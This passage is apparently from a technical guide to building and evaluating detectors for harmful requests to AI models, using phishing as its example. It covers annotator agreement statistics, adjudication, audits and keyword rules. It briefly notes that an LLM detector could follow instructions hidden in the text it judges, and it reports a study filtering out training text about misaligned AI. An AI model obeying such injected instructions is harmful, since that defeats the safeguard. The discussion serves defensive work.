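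Different scales give the same kappa different labels. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, reviewers given detailed guidelines reached a kappa of 0.78. Landis and Koch call that "substantial", and on two other scales that Wongpakaran and colleagues list, it is "good" and "excellent". By Krippendorff's standard, it would support only tentative conclusions.

A team could also meet a fixed cut-off by changing the sample or the coefficient, without improving its guidance. The two reviewers in the worked example would pass at 0.6 on a balanced sample and fail on one with 1% positives. Replacing borderline cases with obvious phishing could also raise kappa. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two hospital raters had a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.885 on the same decisions, so the verbal label went from "substantial" to "almost perfect".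 Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, consider the Landis and Koch scale inappropriate for AC1 and warn that kappa values from different studies are comparable only in broad terms.

High agreement doesn't make the labels right, either. If all three phishing reviewers forget ruling A and mark ready-to-send staff exercises negative, they will agree on those labels and all of them will be wrong. James distinguishes reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which is whether the labels measure the intended thing. The builders can check validity by comparing some of the labels with an expert's.

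Kappa is much more useful for comparing two versions of the guidance on the same texts. The values of 0.15 and 0.78 in the hate speech experiment are comparable because every group labelled the same 200 posts, so prevalence and difficulty were equal. The phishing team can make the same kind of comparison, but it needs different reviewers for each version, because anyone who labels the conversations twice will remember them.

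### What to report

Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering one afterwards, and reporting it with raw agreement, the share of positives and at least one other coefficient. Geijer and colleagues also suggest using two or more coefficients, which should support the same conclusion. For a rare category, kappa and AC1 often don't, which is a reason to look at the positives separately.

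For phishing, Fleiss' kappa is a sensible main coefficient with three reviewers, and Cohen's kappa with two. Positive agreement should be reported alongside it because it is easy to understand and focuses on the texts marked as phishing. It shouldn't be the only measure, because it doesn't correct for chance. Two reviewers who each marked half of the texts as phishing at random would still have a positive agreement of about 50%.

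Suppose three reviewers label the 400 conversations. All three mark 120 positive, two mark another 20 positive, and only one marks another 30 positive. All three mark the remaining 230 negative, including every conversation in the random part. The report might then contain these figures.

| Measure | Result | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Marked positive by each reviewer | 151, 146 and 133 | |
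| Percent agreement, average of pairs | 92% | 89% to 94% |
| Positive agreement | 88% | 85% to 92% |
| Negative agreement | 94% | |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.89 |

The report should also describe how the builders chose the sample, because some of the figures depend on it. Without the 100 random conversations, on which the reviewers never disagreed, kappa would fall from 0.82 to 0.78 and AC1 from 0.85 to 0.78. Positive agreement would stay at 88%, because it doesn't count texts that everyone marks negative. None of these figures measures agreement on live traffic, where phishing is far rarer.

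Before the study starts, the builders should decide what result would make them revise the guidance. They might revise it if the lower end of the interval for positive agreement is below 80%, or if one reviewer marks far more positives than the others. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong label does, so a team that blocks users automatically should set it higher than one that sends flags to staff. The builders also have to read the 50 conversations, out of 400, on which the reviewers split, because the coefficients can't explain why they disagreed.

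## What does disagreement mean, and how is it repaired?

The three phishing reviewers disagreed on 50 of their 400 conversations. A majority vote would settle all 50 but would not show why the reviewers disagreed. Disagreement has four main causes, each with a different remedy.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the guidance | Each reviewer can point to wording that supports the label | Write a ruling and recheck the labels it affects |
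| Slip | The reviewer chooses a different label on a second reading | Correct the label, and retrain the reviewer if slips are common |
| Missing context | Reviewers guess differently about something they can't see | Supply it, or keep the label "missing context" |
| Difference of values or expertise | Reviewers understand the rule and the text but still disagree | Ask an expert about facts, and whoever is responsible for the policy about values |

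Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, use a similar division but have no category for missing context. They warn that gaps in the guidance and differences in values overlap, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing whose view to adopt. For example, the phishing guidance had a gap on staff exercises until version 1.2, when the builders closed it with a ruling that some sensible people would reject.

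*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a study of Reddit comments, gives a rough idea of how much disagreement remains after reviewers recheck their answers. Three reviewers answered a series of questions about what each comment implied, then went back over 47 English comments and sorted their disagreements by cause. All three had originally given the same answer for 34% to 82% of these comments, depending on the question. Once they had corrected errors and accepted answers that were different but equally right, the range rose to 72% to 100%. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different but reasonable readings.

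These figures may be optimistic because the reviewers already agreed about the basic questions on all 47 comments, and they could see each other's answers when they judged their own disagreements. The study also treats a disagreement that follows from an earlier one as a separate type. The phishing team should do the same, because two reviewers who disagree on question 1 will also disagree about the severity level.

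### Finding the cause

The builders can take each disputed conversation through the same steps:

1. Each reviewer labels it again without seeing the others' labels and notes which question in the guidance decided the answer.
2. The builders check whether anyone had to guess about something they couldn't see.
3. Reviewers who still disagree explain their labels and point to the wording they relied on.
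4. The builders look for patterns across all the disputed conversations, by reviewer and by type of case.

The second labelling has to be blind because people who see a colleague's answer may adopt it. A reviewer who changes a label unprompted probably made a slip the first time, but one who keeps changing it may be looking at a borderline case.

Patterns are often more informative than single cases. In 20 of the 50 splits, two reviewers marked the conversation positive and one marked it negative. Suppose the third reviewer, who marked the fewest positives overall, gave the negative label in 13 of those 20. If the 13 have nothing in common, the reviewer may be tired or careless. If nine of them are staff exercises, the reviewer has probably missed ruling A or disagrees with it, and asking the reviewer will settle which.

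Asking reviewers for their reasons takes time, and the answers aren't always reliable. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they made a decision and may invent a justification afterwards. They instead infer each reviewer's rules from the labels. A language model records which features each conversation has, such as "the assistant changes the subject". A program then finds simple combinations of features that predict one reviewer's labels. The researchers compare these with the combinations that predict the experts' labels.

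The researchers tried this method on 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. The raters were supposed to judge only the assistant's final reply, but some misunderstood the task and called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful. Others objected when the assistant changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them, so the researchers treat these cases as gaps in the instructions. When they tested the method on labels from language models, the inferred rules predicted 71% to 83% of them, so an inferred rule is a reason to look more closely at a reviewer's labels. A small team could get much of the benefit by sorting its disputed cases in a spreadsheet.

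Reviewers can also highlight the words that led to their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares such highlights in HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, where reviewers disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. The highlighted words had an average overlap of 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Most pairs who disagreed therefore probably didn't misread the post. They may have drawn the line in different places, or one of them may have misremembered the definition, but the highlights don't show which.

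### Three disputed conversations

In the first conversation, a user asks for a message that appears to come from a bank and asks customers for their date of birth and their mother's maiden name. Two reviewers mark it positive, while the third stops at question 3 and marks it negative. All three keep their labels on a second reading. The two say these details work like a password because banks use them to confirm identity. The third points out that the definition mentions one-time codes and card details but no other personal information. Both readings are fair, so the guidance has a gap. The builders decide that answers to security questions count as passwords, add this to version 1.3, and label the conversation positive.

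In another, a user attaches a document and asks the assistant to make it sound more official while keeping the link. The reviewers' software doesn't show attachments, so one reviewer guesses positive, one guesses negative, and one chooses "missing context". If the operator's privacy rules allow it, the builders retrieve the document and ask all three to label the conversation again. Otherwise they keep "missing context" as the final label and leave the conversation out of the reference labels they use to score detectors. Context can also be missing when reviewers see only part of an exchange. OpenAI, describing its work on self-harm and harm to others, notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages.

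The last user wants a short text in which a son tells his mother that he has a new phone number, and plans to send it to 200 people. Two reviewers mark this negative at question 3 because the text doesn't ask for money. The third, a former fraud investigator, marks it positive because she recognises the opening of a common scam in which the request for money comes after the mother replies. The reviewers disagree because she knows something the others don't, not because anyone misread the text, and a majority vote would have produced the wrong label. The builders check with a second fraud specialist, label the conversation positive, and add a ruling that a message counts if it is the first step in an exchange meant to obtain passwords or money.

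Explaining the rule again won't settle a dispute about values. A reviewer may know ruling A and still mark staff exercises negative because he thinks it's unfair to treat honest trainers as suspects. The guidance is prescriptive, so he has to apply it as written, and the builders pass his objection to whoever is responsible for the policy.

### Screening and calibration

A team can prevent some disagreements by testing reviewers before hiring them. For *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed people to sort sentences from AI models' written reasoning into 16 types of behaviour. They tested 12 candidates, emphasising pairs of labels that are easy to confuse, and hired the eight who scored above 60%. Two groups of four then labelled separate sets of about 350 sentences, reaching Fleiss' kappas of 0.74 and 0.80. They didn't try the task with unscreened reviewers, so it isn't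 clear how much the test helped.

In *Directed Social Regard*, a study of online hostility and support, Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues (2026) chose four reviewers partly for how clearly they explained their reasoning in an interview. Reviewers who can do this should also make it easier for the builders to find the cause of a disagreement.

A screening test for phishing reviewers could use 20 pairs of examples that differ in one detail, which changes the label. If most candidates get the same pair wrong, the guidance is probably at fault. Screening also removes people who read the rules differently, so the remaining reviewers may agree well with each other even if the guidance would still confuse a new recruit.

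After hiring, reviewers and builders work through difficult cases together in calibration sessions. Schouten and colleagues trained their student reviewers on two batches of five discussion threads and held a feedback meeting after each batch. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues also used these sessions to go over labels on which outside reviewers and the company's own auditors disagreed.

An hour a week would let the phishing team discuss about a dozen conversations. Everyone should write down a label and the question that decided it before anyone speaks, so that a confident colleague doesn't sway the rest. If the discussion produces a new ruling, someone has to add it to the guidance, or reviewers who weren't in the room won't know about it. The team should then measure agreement again on new conversations.

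### Adjudication and changes to the rules

Many teams settle disputed labels by majority vote, as Kakkar and colleagues did after reviewing the disagreements together. A vote is quick and good at correcting occasional slips, since two people rarely make the same careless mistake, but it works badly when the minority has better information, as the former fraud investigator did.

Expert adjudication is safer for a test set. The adjudicator should read each conversation before seeing anyone's label, then record a final label, the reason for it and the cause of the dispute. At three minutes each, the 50 disputed conversations would take two and a half hours.

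When a rule changes, some old labels become wrong, but the builders rarely have to redo all of them. The change in version 1.3 affects only conversations that reviewers rejected at question 3. Those rejected at question 1 or 2 still fail, and existing positives remain positive because the new rule only widens the category. If reviewers recorded the deciding question for 4,000 conversations and rejected 240 of them at question 3, rechecking those 240 at a minute each takes four hours, compared with about 67 hours for the full set. Without that record, the builders would have to search for likely cases and would miss some. Once the labels change, they also need to rescore any detector they have already tested, because they measured its earlier results against the old labels.

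### Errors that nobody disputes

Adjudicating the splits does not check the 350 conversations on which all three reviewers agreed. Reviewers can share a misunderstanding, like the raters who judged the whole conversation instead of the reply, so some of those labels may be wrong too.

Agreement can also look high because someone has already removed the disagreements. Friedman and colleagues report Krippendorff's alphas of 0.91, 0.71 and 0.73 for their three scales, calculated after they deleted scores that didn't follow the instructions and reviewed outliers for possible removal. This cleaning may well have improved the data, but the figures don't show how closely the reviewers agreed when they worked alone.

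A regular audit can catch shared errors, but 20 random conversations from the assistant's traffic would have a 96% chance of containing no phishing. Markov and colleagues instead audited ten texts in each category that reviewers had labelled positive and ten that the current model scored above 50%. The first ten reveal false positives, and the second ten give some idea of how many positives the reviewers missed. An auditor labelled all 20, and the team calculated F1 against the auditor's labels.

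An audit of the phishing labels might produce these counts.

| | Auditor says positive | Auditor says negative |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer said positive | 14 | 2 |
| Reviewer said negative | 1 | 3 |

F1 is 2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 2 + 1), or 0.90. If the auditor had rejected one more of the reviewers' positives, F1 would have been 0.87, so a small change from one audit to the next means little. The method is most useful as a warning that reviewers are having trouble with a particular category. It can't reveal phishing that both the reviewers and the model missed.

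Markov and colleagues also used models to search their training data for wrong labels. They split the data into two halves, trained a model on each, and had each model score the half it hadn't seen. They flagged a text whenever the model's prediction contradicted its label. They audited a random sample of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, reviewers relabelled every flagged text.

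Suppose the phishing team does this with its 4,000 conversations and the models flag 160. An auditor checks 40 of them and finds 14 wrong labels, or 35%, so the reviewers relabel all 160. They should do so without seeing the model's prediction, or they may defer to it. Copies of one conversation must also stay in the same half, just as they must stay on one side of the train-test split. Even then, if reviewers made the same mistake throughout the data, both models will learn it and neither will flag it.

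#### A changed label is not always a corrected one

Relabelling can change a large share of a dataset's labels. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, without seeing the original labels. They changed the labels of 27.5% of the prompts, 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

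The 27.5% is not an error rate for all of WildGuardMix, because the researchers deliberately chose borderline prompts, which a group of models had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The students also often disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. If they called about half of the prompts harmful, any two of them would have disagreed on about 22%, so replacing one student's labels with another's would have changed nearly as many labels as replacing the original ones did.

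There is some evidence that the new labels were better overall. In a comparison that changed only the labels, a classifier reached an average F1 of 0.811 when trained on the students' labels and 0.800 when trained on the original ones. The gain is small for so many changes, which is consistent with some being corrections and others being judgement calls that could have gone either way.

### When experts disagree

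Adjudication helps less if the experts would also have disagreed. For their self-harm dataset, Tan and colleagues had three peer supporters and three clinicians label the same 30 messages, recording what each message expressed and how an AI system should respond. Agreement within each group, measured with Gwet's AC1, depended heavily on the label.

| Label | Peer supporters | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
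| The message is benign | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| It expresses distress without self-harm | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| It expresses suicidal intent | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The reply should offer support | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| The reply should give advice | 0.07 | 0.35 |

The high AC1 values should be read with care, since AC1 can be high simply because a label is rare. The unrounded value for suicidal intent was 0.898. With three people and 30 messages, they could have reached that value by applying the label 20 times in total, with a positive agreement of 85%. They could also have reached it by applying the label six times, with a positive agreement of 33% and no message labelled by all three. The low values are easier to interpret. Peer supporters had almost no agreement beyond chance about when to give advice, and clinicians often disagreed about which messages expressed distress.

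The instructions told the practitioners that there was no right answer and that the researchers expected them to disagree. More detailed rules might have increased their agreement, so the results don't show how consistently they could apply a fixed policy.

Clinicians also disagreed when they judged an assistant's replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports 71% to 77% agreement on whether a reply was desirable. If half of the replies were desirable, that would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. The replies were about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on AI, and judging them is a different task from deciding whether a user's message belongs to a category.

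Fraud specialists may agree more easily, since many of their disputes concern how a scam works. The phishing team can test this by having two specialists adjudicate the same 30 conversations separately. If the two often disagree, the definition needs more work before either specialist's decisions can serve as the reference.

### Should the team keep the disagreements?

Some researchers object to reducing several people's judgements to one label. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that there is often no single correct answer and that disagreement carries information about the text. A 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote produce the same final label, but the text that split the reviewers is probably harder to judge. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each reviewer's label separately, which kept the minority's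 answers in the training data.

Majority voting can also repeatedly override the same people's views. When Oesterling and colleagues compared raters by age, sex, education and ethnicity, they found that most groups considered some replies unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. A detector trained on the majority's labels would not learn those concerns. The researchers don't claim that group membership causes the difference, and they warn against using it to predict an individual's views.

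Modelling each reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual ratings on 46 datasets. The methods made larger errors for people who often disagreed with others, the group this approach is meant to represent. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference to the errors. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models should concentrate on guidelines that increase agreement. Their evidence is a correlation, though, and they didn't test whether better guidelines would improve the predictions.

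An operator that enforces a policy needs a single answer for each conversation, because it must either flag the conversation or not. Users can also reasonably expect the same rule to apply to all of them. For phishing, most disagreements have a cause that the builders can fix, such as a missing ruling or an unseen attachment. Treating those disagreements as differences in perspective would leave faults in the guidance.

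The sensible approach is to store one reference label for enforcement and testing alongside every reviewer's original label. The builders can then check whether a detector's errors fall mainly on disputed conversations, reconsider old cases if the policy changes, and see whether the adjudicator keeps overruling the same reviewers. The last check matters most for categories like hate speech, where the overruled reviewers may belong to the group under attack.

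### Protecting the reviewers

Reviewers who label self-harm, threats or abuse may read disturbing text for hours. Tan and colleagues told practitioners in advance what they would see, limited session length, offered debriefing, and let people skip cases or withdraw without penalty. Schouten and colleagues let their student reviewers stop if the material became too much. Friedman and colleagues obtained ethics approval and signed consent before the work began, and hired their reviewers for roughly 20 hours a week.

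Phishing is usually less distressing, but the random part of the sample can contain anything people discuss with an assistant. The builders should therefore offer the same protections and tell reviewers whom to contact if a conversation suggests someone is in immediate danger. They can blur or hide passages that aren't needed for the label, and rotate reviewers between difficult and routine batches.

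Reviewers need a "skip" button that is separate from "unclear" and doesn't ask for a reason. If they have to use "unclear" to avoid an upsetting conversation, the builders may look for a gap in the guidance that isn't there. Another reviewer willing to read the skipped conversation can label it, so that the most disturbing cases stay in the test set.

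## How far do simple rules get you?

Once the builders have settled the disputed labels, they can score a detector against the labels, and the simplest detector to try is a set of rules. A rule is a hand-written test on the text, such as whether it contains a phrase from a list. For phishing, rules can find nearly all the positives, but most of the conversations they flag will be harmless. Rules are therefore more useful for selecting conversations for a slower detector to check than for deciding which ones to block.

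### Why start with rules?

The first rule in Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practices, is "Don't be afraid to launch a product without machine learning." Machine learning needs data, and a model trained for a different problem will probably do worse than a basic heuristic (a rule of thumb). Zinkevich reckons that a heuristic gets a product about half as far as machine learning would, but this is an engineer's estimate, not a measurement.

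The phishing team already has labelled data, but it has other reasons to start with rules. Rules need very little computing power, since an ordinary processor can look up phrases in a fraction of a second. They are also easy to correct. When a rule flags a harmless conversation, anyone can see which phrase triggered it and change the rule the same day.

*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) adds a security reason to use simple rules for the first detector in a system. That detector processes every request, including those from attackers, and a language model in that position might follow instructions hidden in the text it is supposed to judge. Matching text against a list of phrases avoids this risk because it doesn't involve following instructions.

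Writing rules also exposes gaps in the definition. Someone listing words for money has to decide whether a gift card code counts, and version 1.3 of the phishing guidance doesn't settle this. Finally, rules set a score for other methods to beat. An engineer quoted in Yan's *The First Rule of Machine Learning* says a baseline without machine learning helps keep you honest. A language model prompted with the definition could also serve as a first baseline, but it costs more per conversation.

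### Building a phishing rule

The program first normalises the text so that one phrase in a rule matches the different ways people type it. It converts everything to lower case, replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, and rejoins words whose letters someone has separated with spaces. It should then match whole words only. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a keyword score without this restriction, so "harm" matched "harmless" and "fake" matched "fakery". A phishing rule with the same fault would match "PIN" in "shopping".

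That keyword score also went wrong on refusals. A refusal containing "harmful", "illegal" and "address" scored 30, while a dangerous answer with none of the listed words would score 0. The score could therefore fall when an attack succeeded and the model stopped refusing. The phishing rule should search the user's messages separately from the assistant's replies, since a refusal to write a fake bank notice is likely to mention banks and passwords.

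The builders then use the definition to list phrases in two groups. One group covers trusted senders, such as "bank", "payroll" and "supplier". The other covers what the sender is trying to get, such as "password", "one-time code" and "new account number". Either group alone would flag a great deal of ordinary conversation, so the rule requires at least one phrase from each.

Some phrases are strong enough evidence that a rule can act on a single match. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning web data, uses several lists of bad words to screen web addresses. One match on the strict list is enough to reject a page, but the mildest list requires two. A team building a phishing classifier could likewise flag any text that contains the address of a known phishing site.

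The builders also have to decide how much text to search at once. In the invoice example, the supplier's name and the new account number arrive in different messages, so a rule that checks one message at a time would miss the combination. But a longer text is more likely to contain both kinds of phrase by chance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a similar problem with medical text. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so any filter that kept or removed whole documents had to either discard a lot of harmless text or let through a lot of medical text. For phishing, a window of five user messages might be a fair compromise.

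Phrases such as "is this genuine" and "how do I report" usually come from victims, so the rule can exclude conversations that contain them. But an attacker could add the same phrases to escape detection, so the exclusion should apply only when the user hasn't also asked the assistant to write or rewrite something.

#### Testing each term

Finally, the builders test every term on labelled conversations set aside for development. This set might contain 300 positives and 2,700 negatives, many of them hard negatives.

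| Term | Positives containing it | Negatives containing it | Share positive | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "confirm your details" | 84 | 36 | 70% | Keep |
| "one-time code" | 45 | 55 | 45% | Keep |
| "gift card" | 12 | 48 | 20% | Keep, because no other term catches 9 of the 12 |
| "urgent" | 90 | 510 | 15% | Drop, because other terms catch 89 of the 90 |

The share of positives is useful for ranking terms, but to decide which to drop, the builders also need to know how many positives they would lose without each term.

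The share also depends on the mix of conversations. "Confirm your details" appears in 28% of the positives and 1.3% of the negatives. At those rates, it would match 56 phishing conversations and about 1,330 harmless ones in a day's traffic, so the share would fall from 70% to 4%. The true figure should be somewhat higher, because ordinary conversations resemble phishing less than the hard negatives do.

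The whole process might go as follows on one day's traffic.

| Version of the rule | Flagged | Phishing caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase from either group | 31,000 | 198 | 99% | 0.6% |
| A phrase from both groups | 9,000 | 194 | 97% | 2.2% |
| With exclusions | 7,000 | 192 | 96% | 2.7% |
| After dropping weak terms | 5,000 | 190 | 95% | 3.8% |

The finished rule wrongly flags 4,810 of the 99,800 negatives, a false positive rate of 4.8%. Its F1 is only 0.07. Staff would need about 167 hours a day to check the flags at two minutes each. But the rule also clears 95,000 conversations, and only ten of those involve phishing.

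In practice, nobody would know that there were exactly 200 positives, so the builders have to estimate recall from the positives they have labelled. If they found many of those by searching for phrases, the estimate will be too high for a rule made of similar phrases. They should therefore calculate recall separately for positives that came from other sources, such as the random sample or fraud complaints.

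### The Deep Ignorance filter

*Deep Ignorance* shows what rules can do on a much larger scale. The main training dataset that O'Brien and colleagues filtered for text on biological threats had about 410 million documents, so they used a list of terms, called a blocklist, to decide which ones needed a closer look. They built the list in four steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read 15,231 papers on the target topics and extracted scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in general text.
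2. The same model considered each term on its own and confirmed that it was relevant to biological risk.
3. The researchers compared how often each term appeared in the target papers and in general biology papers, and dropped those that were too common in general biology. At least 40% of each remaining term's occurrences were in the target papers. They chose 40% by trying several values on a validation set.
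4. This left 6,178 terms. A document needed at least two of them to be flagged.

A published sample of 100 terms includes the names of several virus groups, but also "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". If one matching term had been enough, the blocklist would therefore have flagged many harmless medical texts. Even with the two-term requirement, it flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main dataset. The rest went into the training data without further review.

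#### What the test scores measured

The researchers tested the blocklist on two sets of documents.

| Test set | Share positive | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, some rewritten as lectures, exams or articles | 43% | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, plus web documents labelled by Llama | 36% | 98.2% | 44.0% |

The web documents can't test recall, because the researchers chose them from pages the blocklist had already flagged. The 98% therefore applies only to scientific papers and rewrites of them. It doesn't estimate how much relevant material remained in the web pages that the blocklist cleared.

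However, they give a better idea of precision on web text. Llama classified only 8,538 of 74,865 flagged web documents, or 11%, as being on the target topics. The test-set figures of 44% and 58% are higher because positives made up more than a third of each set.

The target papers came from WMDP, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and included papers that its developers had used to write the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues explain that this knowledge is a proxy for unsafe knowledge but isn't unsafe in itself, so the labels also didn't mean "dangerous". WMDP's developers had also used keywords to keep the target topics out of the general biology papers, which served as the negative examples. This probably made the blocklist's precision look better than it would have on a random selection of biology papers.

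#### The trained second stage

The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It split long documents into parts and rejected a document if any part scored above 0.0105. Because this threshold was very low, the model rejected many documents whose scores indicated they were probably harmless.

The researchers trained the language models on the main dataset first and then on a smaller one with more scientific text. In the smaller dataset, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, and the two stages together removed 4.96%. The researchers compared the accuracy of models trained with different combinations of filters.

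| Filter used on both datasets | Biological threat questions | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the threat questions, so both filters removed most of what the model would otherwise have learned. The blocklist alone had almost all of this effect. The classifier seems to have preserved slightly more general knowledge, but differences of a point or two could be chance.

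A rule this crude was good enough because wrongly removing a document does little harm when hundreds of millions remain. Even the two-stage filter removed a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their false positive rates are probably high. An assistant that blocked conversations on the same basis would turn away many honest users.

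The savings in computing should carry over to other uses more easily. Building and running both stages added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. The classifier read about one document in 12, so reading them all would have taken about 12 times as much computing at that stage, assuming each document took the same amount.

### A blocklist designed to miss nothing

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, filtered training data with a rule-based blocklist and no second stage. They wanted to know whether a language model behaves worse after training on text about AI systems that turn against people, so they needed a training set with almost none of that material. They labelled 529 documents, 230 of which described misaligned AI or other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with humans. The blocklist had to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training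 data.

They wrote the list by hand, and it has about 685 terms.

| Kind of term | Examples | Number | When it flags a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional AIs, AI organisations and general AI vocabulary | "HAL 9000", "OpenAI", "LLM" | 221 | On its own |
| Intelligent entities | "robot", "autonomous system" | 128 | With a term from the row below |
| Negative or risk-related words | "manipulates", "dangerous", "extinction" | 336 | With a term from the row above |

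The last two rows allow about 43,000 combinations, so a fairly short list can cover many ways of describing a hostile machine. Because the two words can appear anywhere in the document, the list can also flag a factory safety manual that mentions a robot on one page and a dangerous chemical on another. The terms that work alone include "transformer", which can mean either a type of AI model or electrical equipment.

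The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of a smaller dataset used later in training, both under the 10% limit. Models trained on the filtered data chose a misaligned action in 31% of one set of test scenarios, compared with 45% for models trained on the unfiltered data. This suggests the blocklist removed much of the relevant material.

The recall target offers limited reassurance because the researchers used the 230 documents to design the list. They had also found many of their labelled documents by searching for science fiction terms or taking articles from AI safety websites, so both the search and the list could have missed descriptions of hostile AI that use other words. Even if the list caught all of 230 new, randomly chosen positives, its true miss rate could still be about 1.3%. Tice and colleagues think the list is probably unsuitable for training production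 models and suggest multi-stage filters or trained classifiers instead.

### How rules fail

The most obvious weakness of simple rules is that they miss paraphrases. The phishing rule misses the user who wanted to send 200 people a text in which a son tells his mother about his new phone number, because the text names no company and doesn't mention money or a password. Adding "new phone number" to the list would catch this version, but it would also flag ordinary messages from people who have just changed phones.

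Vocabulary also changes, sometimes because people are trying to avoid detection. Zinkevich calls spam filtering "a war" and expects its most useful signals to change constantly. Rules are quick to update, but somebody has to notice the new wording first. The rules won't flag phrases they don't include, so the builders need to check regular samples of unflagged conversations.

Quotation causes the opposite error. A victim who pastes in a fake bank message includes every phrase the rule matches, so the rule flags the victim. The exclusions prevent this only when the victim uses one of the expected questions. More training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Corll's detector for prompt injection (text that tries to override an AI system's instructions) was trained on 5,000 carefully matched examples but still made errors on attacks that someone was only quoting or discussing.

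#### Wrongful flags on some groups

Word lists can also flag text because of the people it mentions. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) reports an audit of four filters for training data and three guard models. Two of the filters were word lists, one of sexual vocabulary and one of slurs. The researchers ran all seven systems on English sentences from the web that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. The table shows the share of sentences that each of five systems flagged.

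| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual vocabulary list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma, a trained toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The sexual vocabulary list flagged mentions of transgender people far more often than mentions of cisgender people, and women more often than men. Such lists ignore context, so they can remove sex education and harmless mentions of the body along with pornography. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often. Stranisci and colleagues attribute this to missing vocabulary, and a list without the slurs used against a group protects that group less.

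Replacing the list with a model wouldn't necessarily help. Both guard models in the table had similar gaps, although the trained toxicity classifier did not have them, at least for these groups.

These percentages are much higher than they would be in ordinary text. According to the paper, they come from sentences that at least one filter had flagged. That can't be true of every sentence, because the four filters' rates for each group would then add up to at least 100%, and for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%. The differences between groups are more informative than the rates, but they don't prove that the flags were wrong, because the sentences about each group may differ in other ways.

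Two students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This isn't a general error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Agreement between the students was also limited, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.46, and they were deciding whether to remove text from training data, which is a stricter test than whether it was offensive.

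A phishing rule could have the same fault if the builders added the name of a country that appears in many of their scam examples. The rule would flag people who live there or send money to relatives there. Before adding any term that refers to a nationality, language or religion, the builders should check how many harmless conversations about that group it flags. They should usually leave the term out.

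### Using rules with another detector

The phishing rule flags 5% of traffic, so it could filter traffic for a second detector that would be too slow or expensive to run on everything. Suppose the second detector catches 90% of the phishing it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless conversations. It would process 5,000 conversations a day and flag about 171 phishing conversations and 240 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 3.8% to 42%, and staff could check each day's flags in about 14 hours.

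Recall would fall from 95% to 85.5%, because the second detector would miss 19 of the 190 phishing conversations that the rule passes to it. The second detector's task is also harder than its score on ordinary traffic would suggest, because almost every harmless conversation it receives mentions a trusted sender along with money or passwords. The builders should therefore measure its false positive rate on conversations that the rule has flagged.

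*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used this arrangement to study the "Make America Healthy Again" movement on Reddit. The researchers searched about 20 billion posts and comments for keywords, but many of the results were irrelevant. "Shot", for example, matched discussions of both vaccines and guns. They then trained a simple classifier to remove the irrelevant results, and it reached 98.2% precision and 97.4% recall. That recall doesn't cover relevant posts with none of the keywords, because the classifier never received them.

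Zinkevich lists four ways to reuse a heuristic once a team has a trained model. For phishing, they would work like this:

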